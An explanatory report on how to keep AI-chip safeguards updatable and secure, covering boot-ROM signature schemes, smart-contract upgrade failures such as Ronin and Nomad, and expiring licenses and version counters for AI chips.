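Even a boot ROM without bugs fails if its signature scheme stops being secure. Anyone who can work out a maker's private key from its public key can sign firmware that every chip relying on that key will accept. Tornado Cash's users faced a similar problem with the elliptic curve their contracts relied on.

Many devices check signatures made with RSA, a scheme from the 1970s. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the private key. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026), who works at Anthropic, published the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that Weis used idle GPUs and that the previous record, for an 862-bit number, had been set 16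 days earlier.

The result does not break the 2048-bit keys in common use. The best public factoring method for ordinary computers takes an amount of work roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit key, and a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as an 896-bit key. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* gives the same figure for 2048 bits and listed keys of that size as unbroken on December 1, 2026.

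RSA keys of 1024 bits, which standards bodies have long discouraged, are at real risk of attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found more efficient ways to factor these keys and to forge their signatures. Earlier, in September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery technique that is practical at 1024 bits and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. Forgery matters for a boot ROM because an attacker needs only one valid signature on unauthorized firmware.

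Built-in keys tend to stay in use after the assumptions behind their security no longer hold. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes a 512-bit key that Netscape included in its browser in March 1999 to verify the identity of websites. Researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year, and Netscape removed the key in 2002. McPherrin factored the key on a desktop computer in 2026. A browser maker can remove a weak key in the next version, but a chip with the same key in its ROM would continue to accept it.

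Even 2048-bit RSA may not last long enough for a chip now being designed. A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key size, and NIST, the US standards institute, plans to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a chip released in 2028, with a successor in 2030, would remain useful for frontier work until about 2033 or 2034.

Choosing a newer scheme brings the opposite risk, because cryptographers have had less time to attack it. HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported on July 28 that an AI model working with one researcher had found a much better attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version,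 from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended security, and HAWK's main attraction had been its small size.

NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its designers. The review process caught the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK. Anthropic found that the attack does not apply to the other candidates or to lattice-based cryptography in general, the family to which HAWK belongs. If a chip maker had already put HAWK-256 in a boot ROM, it could not have replaced the algorithm in the chips it had sold.

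### Second schemes and spare keys

Post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are the obvious replacement for RSA. NIST has standardized a lattice-based scheme, ML-DSA, and schemes based on hash functions. Hash-based signatures are a conservative choice for the first link in the boot chain because they are secure as long as the hash function is, and cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades. They are much longer than RSA signatures, and some versions require the signer to keep track of one-time keys and never reuse one.

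Lattice schemes are efficient, but making them the only fixed scheme would be unwise. *Is RSA broken?* links to an initial assessment by CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. NIST had wanted alternatives well before then. A January 2025 NIST presentation, PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes*, lists its main interest as general-purpose schemes that do not use structured lattices. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) called the standardization effort "cryptographic insurance".

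A chip maker can get similar protection by building in two signature schemes, but the benefit depends on how the ROM combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that each scheme has a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life and that the failures are independent. If the ROM requires valid signatures under both schemes, the chance that an attacker can break the protection is 1%. If either signature is enough, the chance is 19%. In practice, the failures may not be independent, since two schemes from the same mathematical family could easily fail together. Requiring both signatures also means that the maker can never update the chip again if it loses either private key, and the second scheme adds permanent code that might contain a flaw.

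Yubico customers who used their keys to sign documents or email could switch to RSA or Ed25519, two other schemes already on the device. These alternatives helped much less with ordinary logins, which relied on the affected scheme by default.

Spare keys let the maker replace a stolen signing key. The maker stores the fingerprints of several public keys in the chip, signs with the first, and keeps the private halves of the others offline. If a thief steals the first private key, the maker sends an update, signed with a spare, that blows a fuse and permanently retires the stolen key. But if all the keys use 2048-bit RSA, an advance that breaks one breaks the spares too. A spare protects against such an advance only if it is longer or uses a different signature scheme, and the code to verify its signatures must be in the ROM when the chip is made.

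Designers can also limit how much they have to predict, because only the boot ROM's check needs a scheme that will last as long as the chip. Firmware can check everything loaded later with whatever scheme is best at the time, and the maker can replace that scheme by updating the firmware.

### Proofs and open designs

Code that can never change warrants far more effort to get it right. Formal verification is the most rigorous method available. Engineers write what the code must do as a mathematical statement, then prove, with software that checks every step, that the code does it for every possible input. For a boot ROM, one statement might be that the ROM never starts firmware without a valid signature under a stored key, and another that no input can make it write outside the memory set aside for it. Tests can only sample the possible inputs, because a 1,000-byte firmware header can take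 2^8000 different values.

The method suits boot ROMs because they are small and have a narrow job. It is much less suitable for a ruleset for AI training, since people may disagree about the rules and will want to change them.

The published flaws give a rough idea of how much proofs would help. The Tegra flaw and Apple's 2019 flaw were memory errors in code, which a proof of the second statement would have ruled out. Paradigm Shift traced Apple's 2026 flaw to the chip's USB hardware, and a proof that assumed the hardware worked as documented would not have revealed it. Intel's flaw was also in hardware, and the Infineon library could compute correct signatures while leaking the key through physical side effects. A proof about the code alone would probably have ruled out two of these five flaws. Verifying the hardware design as well could have ruled out more, but only if someone had thought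 to specify the property that failed. Euler's developers had the same difficulty with their design.

Open designs let outsiders look for problems the designers overlooked. OpenTitan and Caliptra, which the flexHEG proposal suggests as starting points, publish both their hardware designs and their boot code. Each keeps a small ROM fixed and puts most functions in signed firmware. Anyone can study the ROM, or try to prove properties of it, before a manufacturer commits it to silicon.

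The flaw in Infineon's library is an argument for that approach. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2024), apparently quoting the researchers who found the flaw, wrote that it was more than 14 years old and that Infineon's chips had passed about 80 certification evaluations in that time. A blog comment is a weak source, but if those numbers are right, repeated expert review by a few approved laboratories missed the flaw for over a decade. Open code offers no guarantee either, since Balancer's was public and several firms had audited it.

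A published design also does not prove that a particular chip matches it. Petrie and Aarne want third parties to be able to verify the finished system. They note that a safeguard whose circuits are spread throughout an AI chip would be harder to disable but also harder to audit. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in separate blocks, which the maker could open to inspection while keeping the rest of its design secret.

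Outside inspection of the boot code is more useful before manufacturing begins. If outsiders first see the code when the chips go on sale, the maker can use what they find only in the next generation. Liquity held its five-week competition before releasing contracts that it could never change, and a chip maker could do the same with its boot code.

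## Upgrade proxies and the faults that upgrades introduce

Liquity's team had to ask every user to move to its corrected contracts because the old ones could not redirect them. To correct a contract without moving its users, developers put a proxy in front of a replaceable implementation. The proxy is a permanent contract that holds the data and the money.

### How a proxy works

Suppose a user wants to withdraw ten tokens from an upgradeable contract. Meisami and Bodell (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, describe the mechanism, which works as follows:

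1. The user calls the proxy and asks for the withdrawal.
2. The proxy has no withdrawal function, so its fallback function, which handles every request the proxy does not recognize, takes over.
3. The fallback function reads the implementation's address from the proxy's own storage.
4. It runs the implementation's withdrawal code through an instruction called DELEGATECALL. An ordinary call would run that code on the implementation's data, but DELEGATECALL runs it on the proxy's data. The withdrawal therefore reduces the user's balance in the proxy and pays out the proxy's tokens.
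5. The proxy returns the result to the user.

To upgrade the contract, a developer publishes a new implementation, and the administrator replaces the address stored in the proxy. The next call runs the new code. Users keep the same address and balances, and they may not notice the change.

Some proxies cannot be upgraded. A developer can point a proxy permanently at one implementation, which is a cheap way to publish many copies of the same contract. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies, of which only about a third allowed upgrades.

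Most administrators of upgradeable contracts never upgrade them. Qasse and colleagues found that only 0.34% of upgradeable contracts had changed their code, while Wang and colleagues found about 10%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they counted, since Wang and colleagues started with contracts that had already run code from more than one address.

### Where to put the upgrade function

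Developers can put the function that replaces the stored address in the proxy itself, where later upgrades cannot damage it. The main difficulty is that Ethereum identifies each function by a four-byte code, and a function in the proxy can by chance have the same code as one in the implementation. An administrator who meant to call a function in the implementation could then call the upgrade function by mistake. A common design prevents this by letting the administrator call only the upgrade functions and everyone else call only functions in the implementation. Wang and colleagues found no reported incident caused by matching codes.

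The alternative is to put the upgrade function in the implementation. This makes the proxy simpler, and a later version can tighten the rules for upgrades or remove the function to make the contract permanent. But to stay upgradeable, every new version must contain a working upgrade function. If an upgrade installs code without one, or if somebody destroys the implementation, the contract can no longer be upgraded. Destroying the implementation also traps any money in the proxy, because no code is left to release it. In a related accident in 2017, someone destroyed code that many Parity wallets shared, which permanently locked up about $155 million.

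Wang and colleagues found 97 upgrades that pointed a contract at an address with no executable code, and another 47 that pointed it at the zero address, which also has none. If the upgrade function is in the proxy, an administrator can correct the address the same day.

Firmware that contains its own updater has the same weakness, because a bad release can make it impossible to install the next one. A recovery mode in the boot ROM avoids this problem but adds permanent code. The unfixable flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1 was in this kind of recovery mode.

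### What 83,085 upgraded contracts show

Wang and colleagues wanted to study upgrades that had taken place, not just contracts that allowed them. They searched the transaction histories of Ethereum and BSC, a similar network, for contracts that had used DELEGATECALL to run code from several addresses. They then analyzed the compiled code and kept only contracts that read those addresses from their own storage. This excluded contracts with an address written permanently into the code and contracts that ran code from whatever address a caller supplied. Of the 830,387 contracts that remained, 83,085 had changed a stored address at least once.

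A contract's upgrade chain is the sequence of implementations it has used. The 83,085 contracts had only 20,902 distinct chains, because many contracts, especially wallets, run the same code. On Ethereum, an average of nine contracts shared each chain. One faulty implementation can therefore affect thousands of contracts. AI chips would be even more uniform, since every chip of a given model would normally run the same firmware.

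The ledger records these upgrades, so anyone can in principle see them, but in practice people rely on block explorers, websites that present the ledger in readable form. Etherscan and BscScan, the explorers for the two networks, failed to recognize 64,273 (77%) of the upgraded contracts. Upgradehub, a site that tracks upgrades, had no history for 95%. For 319 contracts on Ethereum, Etherscan displayed different code from the code that ran, a mismatch that a developer can create deliberately. An AI chip's attestation could similarly mislead if it reported the firmware in the expected location instead of the firmware that was running.

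Detection tools have also mistaken other contracts for upgradeable proxies. Meisami and Bodell tested Slither, a widely used program for analyzing smart contracts, and found that about 70% of the contracts it flagged as upgradeable proxies were false alarms, partly because it flagged any contract with "Proxy" in its name.

### How upgrades go wrong

Wang and colleagues drew their 37 incidents from four public databases of cryptocurrency thefts and sorted them by cause. They put the money involved at more than $400 million, including about $110 million that an upgrade only froze for a week.

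| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper initialization | 4 | Nobody sets a starting value, or the wrong person can set it | Ronin, about $12 million |
| Collision | 7 | New code misreads old data or no longer fits the contracts around it | EFVault, about $5.1 million |
| Flawed logic | 12 | The new version contains an ordinary programming mistake | SafeMoon, about $8 million |
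| Malicious code | 14 | Somebody uses the upgrade power to install harmful code | Radiant, about $58 million |

The malicious upgrades are a problem of who has the power to upgrade a contract. Most of the other 23 incidents began with an attempt to improve one.

An ordinary contract sets its starting values, such as the identity of its owner, in a constructor, which runs automatically once, when the developer publishes the contract. This does not work behind a proxy, because the implementation's constructor would set the values in the implementation's storage instead of the proxy's. Developers therefore write a separate initialization function, which they must call once, before anyone else does. In October 2022, L2DAO lost 49.95 million of its own tokens after this step failed and an attacker took over as owner. When an upgrade adds new variables, developers must initialize those too.

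Collisions arise because contracts store data in numbered slots, and the compiled code refers to each slot by number, not by name. Meisami and Bodell give the example of a developer who alphabetizes a contract's variables. The new source code looks equivalent, but after the upgrade it reads the owner's address from a slot that holds a number, and reads that number from the slot that holds the address. At EFVault, a savings contract, one slot had held the maximum deposit, a very large number. A new version used that slot for a multiplier in its valuations, but nobody replaced the old value, so the contract calculated enormous profits and paid them out.

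The only safe change to a list of variables is to add new ones at the end. Developers also reserve empty slots for later versions, or calculate slot numbers in a way that makes an accidental overlap very unlikely. Storage collisions caused six of the seven incidents in this class. The seventh froze the money at the lending service Aave because the new version no longer had a function that other contracts relied on.

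The flawed-logic cases vary more. SafeMoon's new version had a misplaced "not" in a permission check, which let everyone except the authorized users create tokens. At XBridge, two upgrades each introduced half of the flaw, so someone reviewing only the changes in the second would have missed it. Ankr lost about $5 million when an upgrade removed a permission check and someone immediately exploited its absence. Wang and colleagues suspected that the removal was deliberate, so the division between mistakes and malicious code is not completely reliable.

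They then searched their dataset for signs of the same problems and found 31,407. These are indications of risk, not confirmed flaws or losses:

- In 19,619 contracts, the standard slot for the administrator's address was empty, often because the developers had used the same owner for upgrades and for daily business. That is poor practice, but it does not by itself let a stranger in.
- Another 187 contracts had gone without an administrator for some time after release. The longest delay on Ethereum was 4,210 blocks, or about 14 hours.
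- In 4,540 cases, an upgrade had removed a function or changed what it returned, either of which could break other contracts.
- The remaining 7,061 involved new code that gave some account more power over users or their assets. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that such code may serve a legitimate purpose.

They did not search for flawed logic or for new variables left unset. To detect these faults, a program would have to understand what each variable was for, which they described as an open research problem. An unset variable caused the failure at Ronin.

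### Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain for games. Its bridge lets people move tokens between Ronin and Ethereum by locking them on one network and issuing equivalents on the other. According to Three Sigma, a withdrawal needed approval from at least 70% of the bridge's 22 operators, or 16 of them.

On August 6, 2024, Ronin upgraded the bridge through its normal governance process. The new version relied on stored voting weights for the operators, but the upgrade script omitted the step that set them. Unset numbers default to zero on Ethereum, so the approval threshold, 70% of the total weight, was also zero. The bridge still checked every withdrawal against the threshold, but a withdrawal with no approvals could now pass.

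About $12 million left the Ronin bridge before Ronin paused it. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reported that the pause came about 40 minutes after the first suspicious transaction, after white hats (people who look for flaws in order to report them) alerted Ronin to the problem. The bridge held more than $850 million at the time, and a separate limit on the size of each withdrawal, which the upgrade had not disabled, kept the loss to about 1.4% of that. The people who took the money returned it, and Behnke's *Explained* (2024) reported a reward of $500,000.

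Ronin then hired the security firm Beosin to examine the contracts, the upgrade script and the proposed repair. Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024) found no major issues in the contracts and confirmed that the weights were the only values left unset. Even a perfect audit of the contract code could therefore have missed the fault, which was in the script.

The repair needed no new code because the contract already had a function that could set the weights. Beosin tested the repair in a simulation with the pause lifted. A withdrawal with fake credentials succeeded before the repair and failed after it. A similar test before August 6 would have exposed the problem.

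The bridge reopened about a month later, after audits by two outside firms. Coinspeaker's *Ronin Network Reopens Bridge after $10M Exploit in August* (2024) reported that the team promised not to update the bridge's code again. Keeping that promise would prevent another bad upgrade, but it would also leave users exposed to any remaining flaw until they move to a different bridge.

### Nomad

Nomad's bridge failed in much the same way two years earlier, with far larger losses. On August 1, 2022, hackers found that it accepted messages without proper authentication, and hundreds of near-identical transactions emptied it within hours.

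The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against the company behind Nomad. It alleges that about $186 million was taken and that users eventually lost more than $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations.

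Accounts of the cause differ slightly. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* attributes the theft to a routine implementation upgrade that marked an all-zero value as trusted. Rezaei and colleagues describe an initialization function called with the wrong argument during an upgrade. According to the FTC, a code update of June 21, 2022 interacted with an entry already in the contract's initialization table. If the FTC is right, a reviewer would have needed to know what data the live contract held, as well as read the new code, to find the flaw.

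The FTC also alleged that Nomad made the update in response to a security audit. Tong wrote in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that the faulty code appeared after the audit had begun, and that the auditors had reviewed only 18.6% of the deployed code in the critical file. Nomad had therefore deployed changes made after the security review without a similar review.

Nomad's tests also missed the mistake. They mostly checked that the bridge accepted valid messages, which it still did, and nobody had tested whether it rejected invalid ones.

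When the theft began, a social media user alerted Nomad, whose lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. Nomad had no emergency switch, so the incident manager had to exchange snippets of code by chat with an engineer on a plane, and the bridge was empty by the time they shut it down.

Wang and colleagues warned that their collection of 37 incidents might be incomplete. It does not include Nomad, whose loss was larger than any in the collection. Rezaei and colleagues used different criteria to study 50 attacks. They traced four, with losses of $215.5 million, to unsafe deployment or upgrading of code that had no bug of its own.

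### How a legitimate update can turn a safeguard off

Ronin's upgrade went through the proper approval process, and Nomad's own developers made theirs to address an audit. In both cases, a security check stayed in place but stopped rejecting what it should have. Secure boot and k-of-n approval would not prevent such faults, because they establish who authorized an update but don't test whether it works.

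An on-chip safeguard could fail in the same way. Suppose new firmware stores the limit on training operations in a new location, and nobody copies the old value across. The firmware has a genuine signature, so secure boot accepts it, and attestation correctly reports that the chip has the latest version. If the new location contains zero and the firmware interprets zero as "no limit", the chip will not enforce the limit.

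If the firmware instead takes zero literally, the chip refuses to do any training. That would be a serious outage for a compliant data center, but its operators would complain immediately and the maker would find the mistake. An owner whose chips allow too much would have no reason to complain. Even at Nomad, where the mistake put users' own money at risk, the company learned of it only during the theft, almost six weeks after the update.

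Designers therefore have good reason to make a safeguard reject requests when a value is missing. They can also test each update with requests that the safeguard should reject. Rezaei and colleagues recommend pausing a contract before an upgrade and unpausing it afterwards, which would let developers run these tests before anyone can exploit a mistake.

A second limit that the update does not change also helps, as Ronin's withdrawal cap did. On a flexHEG, the baseline ruleset might serve as this limit, provided ordinary updates cannot alter the values it depends on.

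Simple plausibility checks can also catch some mistakes. In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because of faulty price-feed code that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). Live Bitcoin News reported that the contracts valued a token worth almost $2,200 at $1.12. Neither account describes a proxy upgrade, so this may have been a simple configuration error. A rule that held any sudden price change of more than 90% for human review would have caught it.

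Larger losses in 2026 had other causes. OpenZeppelin found no faulty contract code behind the $292 million KelpDAO loss in April, and Zealynx described an attack on the Humanity project in which the attacker used a valid signature to install malicious code.

### Comparing versions before release

Most analysis tools examine one version of a contract at a time, so they can report a flaw but not whether an upgrade introduced it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *USCSA*, presented a tool that compares versions. It converts the old and new code into trees that represent their structure and lists the differences. It also scans both versions for known types of flaws, and then estimates whether a particular change caused a particular flaw by calculating

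score = 0.3 · position + 0.25 · pattern + 0.3 · meaning + 0.15 · type of change.

Each component ranges from 0 to 1. The position score, for example, is 1 if the change and the flaw are on the same line and 0.5 if they are three to five lines apart. When the total is above 0.6, the tool treats the change as the likely cause of the flaw. A large language model then reviews the match and suggests a correction.

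Li and colleagues ran the tool on 3,546 upgradeable contracts and checked a random sample of 500 by hand. Of the problems the tool reported, 92.26% were real (its precision), and it found 89.67% of the real problems (its recall). It may have missed more than this recall figure suggests, because the manual check could not count flaws that the reviewers also overlooked. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the tool's explanations are unstable for complex contracts, where the potential losses are often largest.

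Comparing two versions of the source code would probably not have revealed Ronin's mistake, because the step was missing from the upgrade script. To find such an error, developers need to rehearse the whole upgrade on a copy of the live system, including its stored data, and then attempt operations that the system should reject.

Other tools deal with narrower problems. OpenZeppelin's software checks an implementation before release and enforces initialization. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found few uninitialized implementations in use, which they take as a sign that developers manage the risk well. But they found no remedy for four of the eight types of risk they identified, including new variables left unset.

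To catch unaudited changes like Nomad's, the security firm Zellic built a tracker that compares the code a project is running with the code its auditors reviewed. Tong, writing for the firm, argued that the tracker would have drawn attention to Nomad's changes before the theft. Tong conceded that this argument was made in hindsight, and Zellic has a commercial interest in it because it sells audits. The tracker only shows which code is unaudited, so somebody would still have had to find the flaw in that code.

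Reviews after release are also worthwhile if developers can still fix the code. In July 2025 Trail of Bits reported a serious flaw that a recent release had introduced into Avalanche, a blockchain platform. Avalanche's *DeletegateCall Incident Overview* states that nobody had exploited the flaw on its main network and that an upgrade on November 19 removed it permanently.

A chip maker could use similar methods on its own firmware, but outsiders could not compare versions unless the maker shared the source code. Even without it, a regulator could require each chip to attest to a fingerprint of its firmware and compare that with the fingerprint of the version the auditors approved. This would reveal unaudited changes like Nomad's. To catch a mistake like Ronin's, the attestation would also have to cover the values the firmware uses, such as the current limit on training operations.

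## Signed updates, version counters and expiring licenses on AI chips

When the administrator of a smart contract changes the address stored in its proxy, every user runs the new code from the next call. A chip maker can't update every AI chip at once in this way, because each chip holds its own copy of the firmware and its owner decides when to replace it. Owners have good reason to keep the old version if the new one would restrict them. The published designs for AI chips therefore make the chip stop unless it regularly receives a signed permission from outside.

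### Offline licensing

Researchers at two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, proposed similar arrangements in January 2024. The RAND researchers called theirs "offline licensing". In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

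A license in this design is a small file that a regulator signs. It names one chip, has a license number, and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip handles it as follows:

1. At start-up, or when the previous allowance runs out, the chip looks for a license in its memory.
2. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the license is for this chip, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
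3. It permanently records the number and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops until it finds another valid license.

Petrie's sample license lets a chip run for 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-center GPU. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can apply for licenses by email and load them by hand. A stolen chip would stop when its last license ran out, and a regulator worried about a dangerous new AI capability could stop many chips at once by no longer issuing licenses.

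Petrie counted clock cycles instead of the arithmetic done in training because the aim was only to switch chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. With this simple design, owners lose whatever remains of a license when they turn the chip off.

The chip also needs to record which licenses have been used, in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggested using spare fuses, but thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each license used up one fuse, weekly licenses would use up 100 fuses in less than two years. To make 100 fuses last five years, the regulator would have to issue licenses that each last at least 18 days.

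### What a version counter can and cannot do

The licensing check is firmware, so an owner who could load different firmware would escape it. Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks the maker's signature, but on its own it would still accept versions the maker signed before introducing licensing, which have no licensing check.

A version counter blocks those older versions. Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes one for the company's car computers, which do not start a release if its version number is lower than the number stored in a hardware fuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) called this protection a "critical component" of any firmware-based rules meant to change over time.

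Somebody has to raise the counter on each chip separately. The maker can do it in the factory for new chips, but for chips already sold, Petrie relied on the owners to do it and prove through attestation that they had. The government could make this a condition of favorable treatment in future chip purchases, and the maker could make it a condition of the warranty.

Petrie also warned about flawed releases. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw and version 8 corrects it. A chip whose counter is at 8 can no longer start version 7, but a chip whose counter is still at 6 can load either one, because both have genuine signatures and high enough numbers. The flawed release therefore stays usable indefinitely on every chip whose counter has not moved past it. The maker can take version 7 off its website, but owners may have kept copies with valid signatures. Petrie recommended testing each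 release thoroughly and telling owners to update and raise the counter if a flaw turned up anyway, but an owner who wanted to use the flaw would ignore that instruction.

A maker can also remove a restriction by accident. In February 2021 Nvidia introduced a limiter that halved its RTX 3060 graphics card's Ethereum mining speed (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). A month later, one of Nvidia's driver releases removed the limit in some configurations. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes a company spokesman as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". A version counter does not protect against such a mistake, because the faulty release is the newest one.

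In Petrie's design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the maker's signature protects it from tampering. But whoever can sign firmware can also replace the regulator's key or leave out the meter. Petrie wanted somebody other than the maker to decide on licenses, since a maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers, but the maker would still hold the more basic power to change what a license does.

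### Voluntary and forced updates

In the flexHEG design, several parties may have to sign each new firmware version. Petrie and Aarne found that whether owners could then be allowed to choose when to install updates depends on what the device is for.

If a flexHEG only attests, voluntary updates are enough, because each attestation identifies the set of guarantees behind it. A regulator can stop accepting reports from devices without the update, as with AMD's microcode patch, and an owner who declines the update can then no longer prove anything to that regulator.

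If a device has to enforce new rules, voluntary updates are not enough, because the owner can avoid the rules by not installing the update. Sending the device an order to update or shut down would not help either because, as Petrie and colleagues pointed out, the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block the order. The owner can also block a license but cannot forge one, so a license that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch.

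Petrie and Aarne's remedy is a license that expires and also names a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor lets the AI chip run only if both of these conditions hold:

time since last license ≤ license length

installed version ≥ minimum version named in the license.

Suppose version 12 of the firmware contains a new rule, and the regulator starts issuing licenses that require version 12 or later. If the owner of a chip running version 11 loads one of these licenses, the chip stops until it is updated. If the owner doesn't load one, the chip stops when its old license expires. In both cases the owner must update to keep using the chip, and the version counter then prevents a return to older firmware.

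This works well for replacing outdated rules. It is less dependable against a flaw in the licensing check itself, because the old firmware compares the version numbers. The part of the firmware that reads licenses therefore deserves some of the care that makers should give a boot ROM.

The device also has to measure how long a license has been in use, with either a secure clock or a count of cycles. With a cycle count, an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up their allowance, then keep using old firmware long after everyone else had updated. Petrie and Aarne suggested requiring usage reports to prevent this. In 2024, Petrie had described a similar problem, that owners might stockpile unused licenses in case a regulator stopped issuing them. He proposed that regulators demand proof of use before granting more. A clock avoids the problem, but it has to keep accurate time even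 when the device has no power.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a variant in which the firmware itself has an expiry date. After that date, the device locks, or reverts to a baseline ruleset if it has one. A regulator can renew a license without changing anything else, but expiring firmware requires the parties to agree on a new version before the old one expires, and every device would stop if their negotiations failed.

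Aarne and Petrie therefore proposed letting some of the parties extend the life of the current version. But after all the parties had approved a stricter version, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in its own data centers. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed. One possible safeguard is to keep each party's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can produce two conflicting approvals. They left the details to further research.

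### How long a license should last

The longer a license lasts, the longer a chip's owner can put off a correction. Petrie and Aarne gave the example of a three-month license, which would let an owner ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses make more work for operators and leave them more exposed to interruptions.

Petrie and colleagues suggested requiring an update about every three months and making the interval adjustable. Aarne and Petrie used the same figure for ordinary firmware, but thought the first versions might last only one month so that the parties could quickly correct early bugs. They expected the interval to lengthen as the firmware matured, and perhaps to shorten again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. These figures are examples and do not come from a calculation.

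Suppose chips must adopt any new rule when they renew their licenses, and renewal dates are spread evenly. If a license lasts L days, a share t/L of the chips will have had to adopt a new rule t days after it appears, for t up to L, and the average wait is L/2 days. With a 90-day license, a third of the chips have the rule after 30 days and the average wait is 45 days. With a 30-day license, every chip has it after 30 days.

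An owner who knows that a rule is coming can keep the old terms for longer than average by renewing every license the day before the rule takes effect. The regulator can counter this by issuing shorter licenses in the preceding weeks, so that they all end on the same date.

Longer licenses, however, tolerate outages better. If chips renew when half of a license remains, an outage of the licensing service stops no chips if it lasts less than half the license term. That allows 45 days for repairs with a 90-day license but only 12 hours with a daily one. Short licenses also make the signing key easier to steal, because a regulator that signs every day must keep the key in constant use. A regulator that signs four times a year can keep it offline in a vault.

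The work of renewing licenses is probably the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. For data centers that owners isolate for security, Petrie and Aarne suggested data diodes, which are one-way data links. Licenses could then arrive automatically with no risk of data leaving by the same path.

### Staggered installation

Aarne and Petrie also considered an agreement between states that would not force updates. Each state would attest to the firmware version on its devices, and the threat of retaliation would encourage all of them to keep that firmware up to date. If devices allowed it, a state could attest to the new version and then secretly reinstall an older one. Version counters prevent this, but they also prevent a state from undoing an update for legitimate reasons.

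Suppose two states agree to halve the largest permitted training run. State A installs the new ruleset on Monday, but State B reports a delay. Until B updates, it can train at the old limit and A cannot, because A's version counters prevent it from reinstalling the old ruleset. If A foresees this, it will wait for B to update first, and B has the same reason to wait for A.

B's advantage can last only until its licenses expire. Three months may still be too long, since developers have trained large models in less time. A common expiry date would remove most of the advantage.

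States could also update their chips in stages. Petrie and colleagues suggested a similar approach for voluntary commitments that each side makes only if the other does, with the two sides taking turns committing part of their devices. If each state updated a tenth of its chips per turn, neither would ever be ahead by more than a tenth of its chips.

Expiring licenses also help with missing chips. A state might claim that some of its devices were lost in transit and so cannot attest to their firmware, when it has moved them to a secret data center. If the devices need licenses, the other parties do not have to decide whether to believe the claim. Lost chips need no renewal, so their licenses can be left to expire.

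### Newer designs

A licensing check in firmware is a single mechanism, so an owner with the right equipment may be able to interfere with it physically, and better updates cannot fix this weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right, and performs it only while it has its own valid license. To use the chip without permission, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

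Each block generates a random number and sends it out. The authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation subtracts one, and turning the chip on resets the allowance to zero. A license is valid only for the random number it was signed for, so the owner cannot reuse it.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like Nvidia's H100.

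The design moves the licensing check from a patchable layer to a fixed one by building both the logic and the authorizer's public key into the circuit. Petrie preferred a built-in key to one written into the chip after manufacture, because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. But the public key on existing chips can't be replaced, so anyone who stole the matching private key could license those chips without limit. Petrie suggested using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only one batch.

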